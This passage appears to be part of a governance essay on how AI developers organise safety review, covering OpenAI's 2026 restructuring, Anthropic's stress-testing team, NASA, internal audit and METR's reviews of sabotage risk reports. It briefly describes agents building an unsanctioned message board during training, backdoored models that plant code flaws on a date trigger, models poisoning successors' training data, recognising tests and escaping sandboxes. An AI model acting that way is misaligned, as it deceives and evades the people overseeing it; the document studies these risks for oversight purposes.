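Builders also lose if their model does harm, but this doesn't cancel out the first premise. That loss is uncertain and falls on the whole company, whereas everyone knows who missed a launch date.

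The second premise has good experimental support. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a $100,000 lawsuit and predict what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' when students learned which side they were on before reading the case, but only about $7,000 higher when they learned it afterward. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading, so asking a developer to be objective at the final meeting comes too late.

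The third premise is only partly true inside a company. Working on a separate team frees a safety reviewer from a particular deadline and from having to get along with the people who set it, but if she owns shares, she still gains from a successful launch. OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at around $1 trillion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

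The main objection to a separate team is that it rarely has the same evidence as the developers. It gets most of its facts from them, which is the information dependence that Vaughan described at NASA. A fair-minded reviewer who relies on a flattering report may judge a model less accurately than a biased reviewer who watched the training run.

### The argument for working alongside developers

The opposing argument also has three premises:

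1. Signs of danger often appear during training, before anyone runs a formal test.
2. Someone who works with the developers every day sees these signs sooner and understands them better.
3. A problem is easier to fix if someone finds it early.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first and third premises, because agents began using their message board during training, and the habit was probably harder to remove once they had learned it. The second premise is plausible, but a person who sees a sign won't necessarily raise it. A team at OpenAI noticed the board in May, but the tests continued.

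Safety staff sometimes stay silent because they have come to share the aims of the people around them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not done more about risks at big banks before the financial crisis. Many of these supervisors worked inside the banks. One employee told him that he had seen "capture" set in within three weeks. That is one person's impression, but capture could plausibly happen without any dishonesty. A safety researcher who hears every day why a flaw is tolerable may eventually stop noticing it, much as NASA's engineers got used to burnt O-rings.

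The other objection is that nobody sees all the evidence. Specialists embedded in different teams can each know only half of what makes a system dangerous, like the attack and escape testers in the formal account.

### Seeing a problem and objecting to it

A reviewer prevents harm only if she both sees a sign of danger and objects to it. Suppose that 100 dangerous models each show one such sign during development. The percentages in the following table are invented.

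| Reviewer | Signs she sees | Share she objects to | Models she objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded with developers | 90% | 60% | 54 |
| Separate, relying on developers' reports | 50% | 95% | 48 |
| Separate, with direct access to records | 80% | 95% | 76 |

Slightly different numbers would reverse the order of the first two rows. But the two percentages are multiplied together, so a company gains most by raising the lower one. A separate team that already objects freely needs better access and would gain little from more independence. Embedded staff who see nearly everything need protection when they object.

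A company could also have both kinds of reviewer. If they miss things independently, at least one of them objects to about 76 of the 100 models. But if the separate reviewer hears only about the signs that the embedded one chose to raise, the second review isn't independent and the total stays at 54 or below.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

Sam Altman used to oversee OpenAI's safety and security teams directly. By the spring he had handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to a report in The Information relayed by Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*.

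In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024 and whose work had included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, prepared to leave. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research lead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (aidatumpoint). The head of safety therefore seems to have moved from one step below the chief executive to three steps below, and a warning can be shortened or softened at each step.

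In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement as The Next Web, so the two articles count as one denial. The many articles announcing the team's end mostly repeat the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper had not withdrawn when OpenAI replied.

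Both sides agree that senior people each handle one subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness. This fits the newspaper's account somewhat better, although a team can keep its name and members under a new boss.

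The information the leads share with each other matters more than what the company calls them. Constantin writes that no single team now has all the relevant information. By OpenAI's account, Jain could have it, but only if the leads send her their evidence as well as their conclusions, and she has time to compare it. Some dangers, such as the agents' message board, also don't fit within any one lead's subject.

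OpenAI's denial also doesn't address independence. If Jain thinks a model needs another month of tests, the next two people above her are responsible for research as well as safety. Brockman argues that the change brings "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is the argument for embedding safety staff in development teams, and it may well give them better access. They also have another route for raising concerns, since the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee still existed in October. Three dismissed safety researchers addressed an open letter to both that month, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

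OpenAI probably lost some knowledge in the reorganisation itself. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, as did Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a Wired report that the teams overseeing the alignment of the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" at the time. Groups share more when everyone knows who is expert in what, and several of the people who knew this best had left.

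It is too early to tell whether the new structure works better or worse than the old one. It didn't cause the missed warnings of May and June, which came before the July merger. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, so staff under the new structure could stop a release, at least after a public embarrassment. But David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of the company's safety reports, left and described its culture as "broken". He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "springs from one launch to the next", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. His complaint is about pace, which would be a problem wherever the safety staff worked.

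OpenAI had made a related change earlier in the year by disbanding its seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's mission, so its disbanding is weak evidence about how OpenAI reviews models.

### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic set up this team in early 2024 to look for ways its alignment methods and tests could fail. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, explained the mandate in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The people who run evaluations and build safeguards are the company's first line of defence. Hubinger's team is the second, and it reads their reports to look for flaws.

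The team sends its criticism to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, so the team can't block a release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the criticism, which makes it harder for executives to quietly ignore an objection.

The team also does research, so it doesn't depend entirely on other people's evidence. It builds "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In one project, the team produced models that inserted security flaws into code when told it was the following year. Training the models to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour. If colleagues argue that a certain test would expose a deceptive model, the team can build such a model and try the test on it. NASA's safety staff had no comparable way to check what the shuttle's engineers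 told them.

Even the full sabotage report the team received on Claude Opus 4.6 contained only what its writers included, and it is unclear whether the team can open training logs or monitoring alerts without asking. The team presumably also lacks information that the company itself is known to lack, such as details of the classified use of Claude Gov.

The team is separate from the authors of a report but not from their world. Hubinger and a colleague reviewed the 2025 pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and the reviewers and some of the authors work in the same small research field, where today's critic may be next year's co-author. When a report relies on the team's own experiments, the team is also partly reviewing itself. Anthropic's scaling policy does not specify who sets the team's budget or its leader's pay, which would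 show more about its independence than its title does. (Its published reviews come up in a later section.)

### NASA's technical authority

NASA spent longer than any AI company has trying to combine independence with access. After the *Challenger* accident, it created a safety office at headquarters, but safety staff at its centres still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. In 2003 the *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. With such an authority in place, Lawrence Mulloy would presumably have needed approval from outside the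 programme for his six waivers of the booster constraint.

NASA's first version began in early 2005. The chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual engineers, each of whom had authority over one system or technical discipline. The warrant holders needed information from inside the programmes, so they relied on "trusted agents", engineers who often still had duties to those programmes. This brought back some of the dependence that the board had wanted to remove.

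Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the arrangement that year. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority stayed effective for a long time. In the others, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. The proportions depend on the modellers' assumptions, but the model also showed a more general danger that success makes safety look like a solved problem and leads managers to move the money elsewhere.

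Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, soon replaced the warrants with a mixed design, in which a project's chief engineer works beside the project manager but answers to the engineering department of a NASA centre and is funded from outside the project. Safety and crew health have similar authorities. If an engineer and a manager can't agree, they take the dispute up both chains of command together, if necessary as far as the administrator. A manager therefore can't report a disagreement as resolved while the engineer still objects, as managers did on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

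The new approach had an early test in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam from its fuel tank might damage it beyond repair. Griffin overruled them. They didn't try to stop the flight, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But unlike the senior officials in 1986, he heard the objection before he decided.

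A spacewalk accident in 2013 showed a limit of this structure. Water filled much of the astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet, and he could have drowned. Water had also appeared in his helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed his drink bag without investigating. NASA's investigators found that people had come to regard small amounts of water in a helmet as normal. Flight controllers had also been reluctant to open a formal anomaly report because it took so much work. An independent engineer can overrule a manager only about a problem someone has recognized, and hardly anyone had treated the water as one.

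### Rotation and standing access

A company could also combine knowledge with independence by rotating people from development into review for a year or two. They would know where to look for problems but would no longer have a stake in launching a product.

Research on accounting suggests that frequent rotation can make reviews worse. In 2002 Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found that companies' financial reports were of lower quality when their outside auditor had been with them for two or three years than for four to eight. They found no sign that quality was lower after nine years or more. Auditors' unfamiliarity with a new client seems to have done more harm than friendliness with an old one, although companies that have just changed auditors may differ in other ways. Knowledge of AI training goes out of date much faster, so a reviewer who left development two years ago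 may be a newcomer again. She also shouldn't expect to return to the team she is reviewing, because that would give her a reason to please it.

A company could instead keep its reviewers separate and give them standing access (the third row of the table above), so they can open logs, run the model and attend development meetings without asking each time. This reduces secrecy and gives reviewers a lot to read, and those who attend every meeting may start to think like developers. The company could check whether the access is useful by counting how many of the reviewers' objections rest on something they found themselves rather than on the report they were given.

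OpenAI is trying a version of this with outside evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will get selected models and training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that this falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI grants access according to "what each evaluation needs", which is a need-to-know rule, so OpenAI's staff must still guess in advance which records will matter. Four months is also a short time to learn a company's systems well enough to notice a missing record.

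## Internal audit with a right of access

An internal auditor decides what she needs and the company has to provide it, whereas OpenAI decides which records its visiting evaluators need. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal audit to the 1930s and notes that it is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global association, sets the profession's standards.

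Under these standards, the board approves the audit plan, so a manager can't declare a subject off limits. The auditors have access to any data, systems and staff they need. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board, typically to its audit committee, so a finding doesn't have to pass through the executives it concerns.

The right of access matters most for records that nobody has mentioned, because an auditor who is allowed to list every system and folder can come across them. She may still not see why they matter. Wells Fargo's auditors had plenty of access but asked too narrow a question.

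### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors also promotes the three lines model, which divides up responsibility for risk. The first line is operations, which at an AI developer means the people who train, test and ship models. They are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who help, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the work of the other two and checks whether they do it well.

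Anthropic's stress-testing team belongs to the second line, and the company's scaling policy has no clear counterpart to the third.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate. For example, the risk officer might report that theft of the model's weights is unlikely, and the auditor might add that the estimate leaves out employees with standing access. In the earlier example of the three warnings, an auditor would tell the decider that a team can report "below threshold" after seeing a warning, or that all three results came from one test run.

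Most listed companies use the model, according to Schuett, but it works badly when the lines blur and each group assumes that another has checked. Boards can also receive so many separate reports that they stop reading them closely, which auditors call assurance fatigue. Schuett gives the example of directors who think the company's safety framework is effective but don't know that the company hasn't implemented parts of it. Separate, accurate reports on the framework's design and on its progress could leave them with this belief if nobody compared the two. He therefore recommends that the groups use the same terms and submit joint reports where they can.

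### Schuett's case for AI developers

Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, starts with the board's reliance on executives. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Executives may tell them what they want to hear, and internal audit gives the board a second source of information.

He thinks auditors would find weaknesses in how developers test their models. A company may never test for some dangerous ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out which tests other developers run. Staff who want to release a model may play down a worrying result, so auditors could attend the meetings where they discuss it. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to what a model does in ordinary use, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Auditors with enough technical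 skill could investigate both problems themselves.

An internal auditor who ran her own experiments on deception would be stretching her role, because she would become another tester whose work somebody else would have to audit. It would usually be better for her to check that a competent team has looked for deception and that its results reached the people who needed them.

The argument is stronger for safety frameworks. A framework may require a company to pause if its safeguards are too weak, and a pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Staff could follow the framework's wording but not its purpose. Auditors could discover this by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents.

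Schuett writes that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. Later testimony suggests that it could have helped the directors check at least one fact, whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved one or three enhancements to GPT-4. The answer was presumably on record, and an auditor who answered to the directors could have looked it up without asking Sam Altman, although she could not have told them whether he had misled them on purpose.

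### Friction, capture and able people

Schuett lists drawbacks of internal audits, including that they take up the time of executives and senior researchers and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods used. Repeating the assessment with better methods might have taken weeks or months more.

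He replies that such delays can be in a company's interest, because rushed launches are costly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after the chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, because auditors check whether a company's controls work and might well have missed a few wrong answers. A delay also hurts the company at once, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

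Senior managers can also capture internal audit, meaning that they gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. Career paths are one way this happens, because an auditor who hopes to work for an executive has a reason not to embarrass him. Margaret Christ and colleagues found in 2015 that companies that used internal audit as a temporary post for future managers produced less reliable financial reports.

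Capture is the most serious of the three limits because it can make audit worse than useless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's release process has a serious flaw. An honest auditor would find it 70% of the time, so a clean report lowers the chance to about 7%. A captured auditor would report it only 10% of the time, so a clean report lowers the chance to only about 18%. A board that can't tell the two auditors apart will be much too confident in the captured auditor's clean report.

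Finally, internal audit depends on capable auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett recommends both training auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing. He also suggests asking outsiders for additional checks, since they are harder to capture. He doesn't think these limits are a reason for developers to do without internal audit.

### What to audit

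Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions that Schuett left open. They distinguish audits of models, of systems and of governance.

An audit of a model checks, for instance, whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether filters stop harmful answers when someone attacks them. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new attacks.

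Audits of systems examine the controls around a model, such as security, monitoring and incident response. These controls change more slowly than the model does, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed to check them. Such an audit can establish whether the company would notice an attack on its filters, but not how often attacks succeed.

Governance audits check whether the right people made decisions with the right information. They are the cheapest audits and stay valid longest, but a process can pass one even if it doesn't work in practice. Equifax had written policies for handling incidents and still left its software unpatched.

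Information partitions are mainly a governance problem, but an audit of governance alone would often miss them. Auditors can confirm from the minutes that a committee read a report and discussed it properly, but they can find out what the report left out only by checking the test results.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they start from a list of risks and work out how each could lead to harm and which controls should prevent it. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to auditing tests of cyber abilities, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response. If these are days of one auditor's time, a team of four would need five weeks for the cyber audit. The team could finish that audit between releases, which the paper puts about 110 days apart, but couldn't audit everything before each release.

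### Who should do the work, and how often

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the company and can follow up their findings over several years, and sensitive files stay on the company's own systems. But outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and an engineer who moves into audit may end up checking controls she designed. An outside firm can start quickly and has experience from other industries, but it knows less about the technology, and sensitive data has to leave the company. The firm may also hesitate to criticise a client that buys its consulting services.

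Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could then stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone. This protects secrets but creates a new partition within the audit. A specialist who sees only prepared answers may miss something she would have recognised in the logs, so the company should let her inspect at least a sample of them.

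Audits of high-risk areas are usually annual. That suits governance, which changes slowly, but an AI developer's findings about a model may be out of date within months. More frequent audits take safety staff away from their own work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. A company can also order a "rapid assurance" review, which takes six to eight weeks. Even this would have been too slow for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face came only two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

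Continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks whether controls are working, would be fast enough. For instance, it could raise an alert whenever a test runs without monitoring. But it is expensive to build, and somebody has to audit the software.

### From organisation charts to logs and code

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence an auditor might need into four kinds.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it helps an auditor establish |
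|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who should decide, and by what rules |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether people use the control in practice |
| Technical | Test results, logs, code, model weights | What the model and the systems actually did |

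The risk of a leak generally rises from the top row to the bottom, and so does the evidence's value for checking what happened. An auditor with only the first two rows can say that a company designed a good process, but not that anyone followed it. Professional standards distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, from "limited assurance". An auditor who doesn't get the logs should offer only limited assurance and explain why, so that the board at least knows some evidence is missing.

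The paper describes several ways to give auditors access to sensitive material without making it easy to steal. One is tiered access, in which general auditors read policies and personnel records on the company's ordinary systems, and technical auditors see model weights, attack logs and tests of dangerous abilities.

Technical auditors would do this work in a clean room, a closed environment where they can examine files but not take them away. They would use a virtual desktop on a separate network, with no clipboard, external drives or screen capture, and the system would record what they do. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt a model's weights, they would have to go to a secure room at the company's headquarters.

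A company can also limit how long an auditor has access and how much she can retrieve. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models in a study of deceptive behaviour.

These methods can weaken the audit. Tiered access is a need-to-know rule, so someone has to guess what each auditor will need. It does less harm if the chief audit executive sets the tiers and at least one auditor can see everything.

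Limits on retrieval can cause an auditor to miss rare events. If one test transcript in 1,000 shows a model escaping its sandbox, an auditor who reads 500 at random has a 39% chance of seeing an escape. If she reads 3,000, the chance is 95%. A company could let her search all its transcripts inside the clean room and limit only what she takes out.

### Tracing one release

Suppose a company released a model in March, after its chief executive read a two-page paper. The paper said that the model's cyber abilities were below the company's threshold and that there were no open issues. An auditor wants to know what information had been left out by the time the paper reached the chief executive.

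The auditor starts with the computers that ran the tests, because they recorded every run, including those that nobody wrote up. She then follows the results forward into the test report and the paper based on it.

| Stage | What it contained | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | 40 runs, with a top score of 58% | |
| Test report | 36 runs, with a top score of 41% | A run in which the model had better tools |
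| Reviewers' summary | "Below threshold" | The score, and the threshold of 60% |
| Paper for the chief executive | "Below threshold, no open issues" | The reviewers' question about stronger tools |

Two of the four missing runs crashed, and one used an old snapshot of the model. In the fourth, a tester gave the model better tools, and its score rose to 58%. The tester explains that he left this run out because it didn't follow the standard method. The reviewers asked whether stronger tools would matter, and someone marked their question as answered because the standard tests already included tools.

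Nobody lied, and even the top score was below the threshold. But a chief executive who knew that better tools had brought the model within two points of it might have asked for another week of tests.

Auditors normally check a report against its evidence in two ways: vouching, which starts from a claim in the report and looks for the evidence behind it, and tracing, which starts from a piece of evidence and looks for it in the report. The paper in this example would probably have passed vouching, because its claim about the threshold was true, but only tracing could have revealed the missing run.

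The auditor would also check that the company tested the same model it shipped. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the two models' cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. They also suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite a recorded objection, and for cases where the safety framework changed a decision. If it has never done so, the models may all have been safe, or staff may be treating the framework as a formality.

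Two pages can't describe 40 runs, so some omissions are unavoidable. The auditor has to judge whether each one could have changed the decision, and she should do this before she learns how the model behaved after release. She also needs interviews, because some warnings are never written down, such as the feeling of some OpenAI testers that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off. The company also has to preserve the records. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical finding in which a company had deleted key logs under its normal rules before anyone investigated an incident.

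### Does better internal audit prevent misconduct?

Most of the statistical evidence comes from accounting. Douglas Prawitt, Jason Smith and David Wood studied 218 companies between 2000 and 2005, using confidential survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors. They scored each internal audit department partly on its staff's experience, training and qualifications, and on whether it reported to the audit committee. Companies with better departments did less earnings management, which means adjusting accounts to make profits look better or steadier. For instance, they were less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts.

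Matthew Ege found in 2015 that companies with better internal audit were less likely to have management misconduct. This held after he accounted for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor.

These studies don't establish that internal audit caused the difference, because well-run companies may both behave better and pay for better auditors. Suppose half of all companies are careful, half are careless, and audit quality makes no difference to misconduct within either group. Of the careful companies, 80% have good internal audit and 2% commit misconduct. Of the careless companies, 30% have good internal audit and 8% commit misconduct. Misconduct would then occur at 3.6% of companies with good audit and 6.7% of the others. Ege's adjustments deal with part of this problem, but nobody can measure everything that makes a company careful.

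Another difficulty is that researchers count only the failures that somebody discovers. In 2011, Shu Lin and colleagues studied disclosures of serious control weaknesses at 214 companies. Companies whose internal auditors followed up on old problems disclosed fewer weaknesses, but those whose internal auditors coordinated closely with outside auditors disclosed more, probably because the auditors found more. Schuett also cites a 2020 study that links internal audit with a decline in perceived risk, which could mean the risk fell or only that managers felt reassured.

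Good internal audit therefore plausibly reduces accounting misconduct, but this is not proven. The evidence is much less informative about AI safety, because accountants check records against established rules, while a safety auditor often has to judge whether a new kind of test was good enough. These studies also mostly compare better and worse audit departments, so they can't show how much a company gains by setting up its first one.

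An AI developer could collect better evidence on whether the prospect of an audit reduces omissions by choosing at random which releases its auditors will trace and telling the teams in advance. If reports on those releases left out fewer important results than reports on the others, the prospect of an audit would be a likely cause. Someone would later have to check both groups equally thoroughly. With only a few major releases a year, a company would probably have to include smaller updates.

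### AI developers and stock-exchange rules

Schuett concluded from public information that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he allowed that some might have one under another name or one they hadn't disclosed. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking how developers were governed internally or whether they followed their safety frameworks. The checks they found were mostly security certificates and outside tests of particular models.

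Schuett's conclusion needs a qualification for developers that belong to larger companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta both have internal audit departments overseen by their boards' audit committees. It is unclear how far these departments examine the testing and release of AI models, as opposed to finance and general compliance.

Anthropic is now a listed company. Anthropic (2026) gave 19 November as the first day of trading in its shares on Nasdaq. OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

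The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, so Anthropic doesn't need an internal audit function to stay listed there.

Anthropic needs an audit committee of independent directors, although Nasdaq lets newly listed companies fill the seats over the first year. American law will also require its executives to assess its controls over financial reporting, starting with its second annual report. Listed companies often use internal auditors for this work, so Anthropic has a practical reason to employ some. But the assessment covers the accuracy of its accounts, so Anthropic could meet the requirement without anyone checking how test results reach a release decision.

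Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) attributes this status to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee.

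The board also has a safety and risk committee. As of October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An internal auditor could report to this committee on releases and to the audit committee on the accounts. Both men have other commitments and neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend heavily on whoever explained the evidence.

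## Risk reports, reporting channels and access for outsiders

An auditor who traces a release finds out afterwards what the reports left out. A company can make omissions easier to spot beforehand by writing down its full argument that its models are safe enough and giving it to people who will look for faults. Anthropic has published such reports since 2025, along with reviews of them.

### How a risk report brings evidence together

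Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. The company wrote it for practice, because its policy did not yet require such a report for a model this capable.

The argument rests on three general claims. Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, it can't reliably hide what it is doing during them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. The report then examines nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. For each, it estimates how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's monitoring and other factors.

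To make such an argument, the writers have to collect facts from different teams. For example, to show that a model would have difficulty poisoning training data, they need to learn from evaluators what the model can do, from training staff how data gets into a training run, and from security staff what the monitoring covers. In the earlier example, where one team tested for attacks and another for escapes, anyone defending the claim "this model is not dangerous" would have needed both results.

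Critics can also challenge specific claims in a written argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recommended in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic make clearer which evidence, if wrong, would change the report's conclusion.

But the writers can include only what they know or think to ask about. The message board that OpenAI's agents built would have belonged in a report on sabotage, but the writers might never have heard of it. Length is another problem. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the company's August 2026 report as unexpectedly revealing but complains about another 186 pages to read. A part-time director will probably read a summary, which can have the same omissions as any other.

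### Who could read the redacted text

The public version of the pilot report leaves out some passages. The Stress-Testing Team, other technical employees and METR could read the full text, as they could with the later report on Claude Opus 4.6. Under its current policy, Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance.

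Circulating a risk report widely inside the company helps because an engineer may notice a false statement about her own system. Suppose only five of 2,500 employees would recognise a certain statement as false. If the company picks 200 readers at random, the chance of including at least one of those five is about 34%. Picking people who work on the systems the report describes would be much more effective.

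METR found the redactions in the pilot report small, clearly marked and justified on balance. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR did ask the company to summarise some redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor. The final version mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate but omits the figure.

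Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that disclosing them would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR also corrected some of the reasons given for the redactions. One passage withheld as intellectual property contained none, but it was commercially sensitive.

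Readers can at least see from a marked redaction that something is missing. But Anthropic also privately gave METR information that the Opus 4.6 report didn't mention at all, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included it. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic told METR this and said that people had done a basic check of the unscanned tasks. METR then downgraded an objection, but someone with only the original report couldn't have known about the failure or the check.

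### What the reviewers objected to

The Stress-Testing Team had the same information as the people who wrote the pilot report and did its own analysis of many results. The report's lead author writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues write that the authors did not accept every criticism from the team and METR, and published with some disagreements unresolved. This is better than marking an objection as closed while the person who raised it still holds it.

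METR also agreed with the conclusion. It judged the information reasonably complete, with few places where a little more evidence could have significantly changed its opinion. One gap was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. That difficulty depends heavily on the company's own precautions. METR's other main objections concerned the reasoning. For instance, a model might recognise that it is being tested, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three.

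METR's most useful contribution may have been a follow-up question. It had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind its assessment, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such pressure would make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

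Whoever gave the first answer apparently lacked evidence that the company could find once it looked. Another team may already have known, or nobody may have checked. Either way, the people drafting the report had missed a fact, and they learned it because an outsider asked.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers and compare the two accounts. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. If one employee in ten knew something that contradicted the answers, one interview would have a 10% chance of reaching such an employee, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance.

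METR had more criticisms of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But according to the model's system card, a separate public document on its testing, three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

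The five respondents may have misunderstood the question, in which case following up was reasonable. METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them. Either way, the risk report gave the number of doubtful answers as zero, and someone who read only that report wouldn't have known it had originally been five. Even an undisputed zero out of 16 would be weak evidence, because it is consistent with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view.

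A similar problem appeared in Anthropic's broader February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR considered the section's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

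### Reviews that come after the release

Evidence from after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026, after the model was public. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in use for weeks without a major incident.

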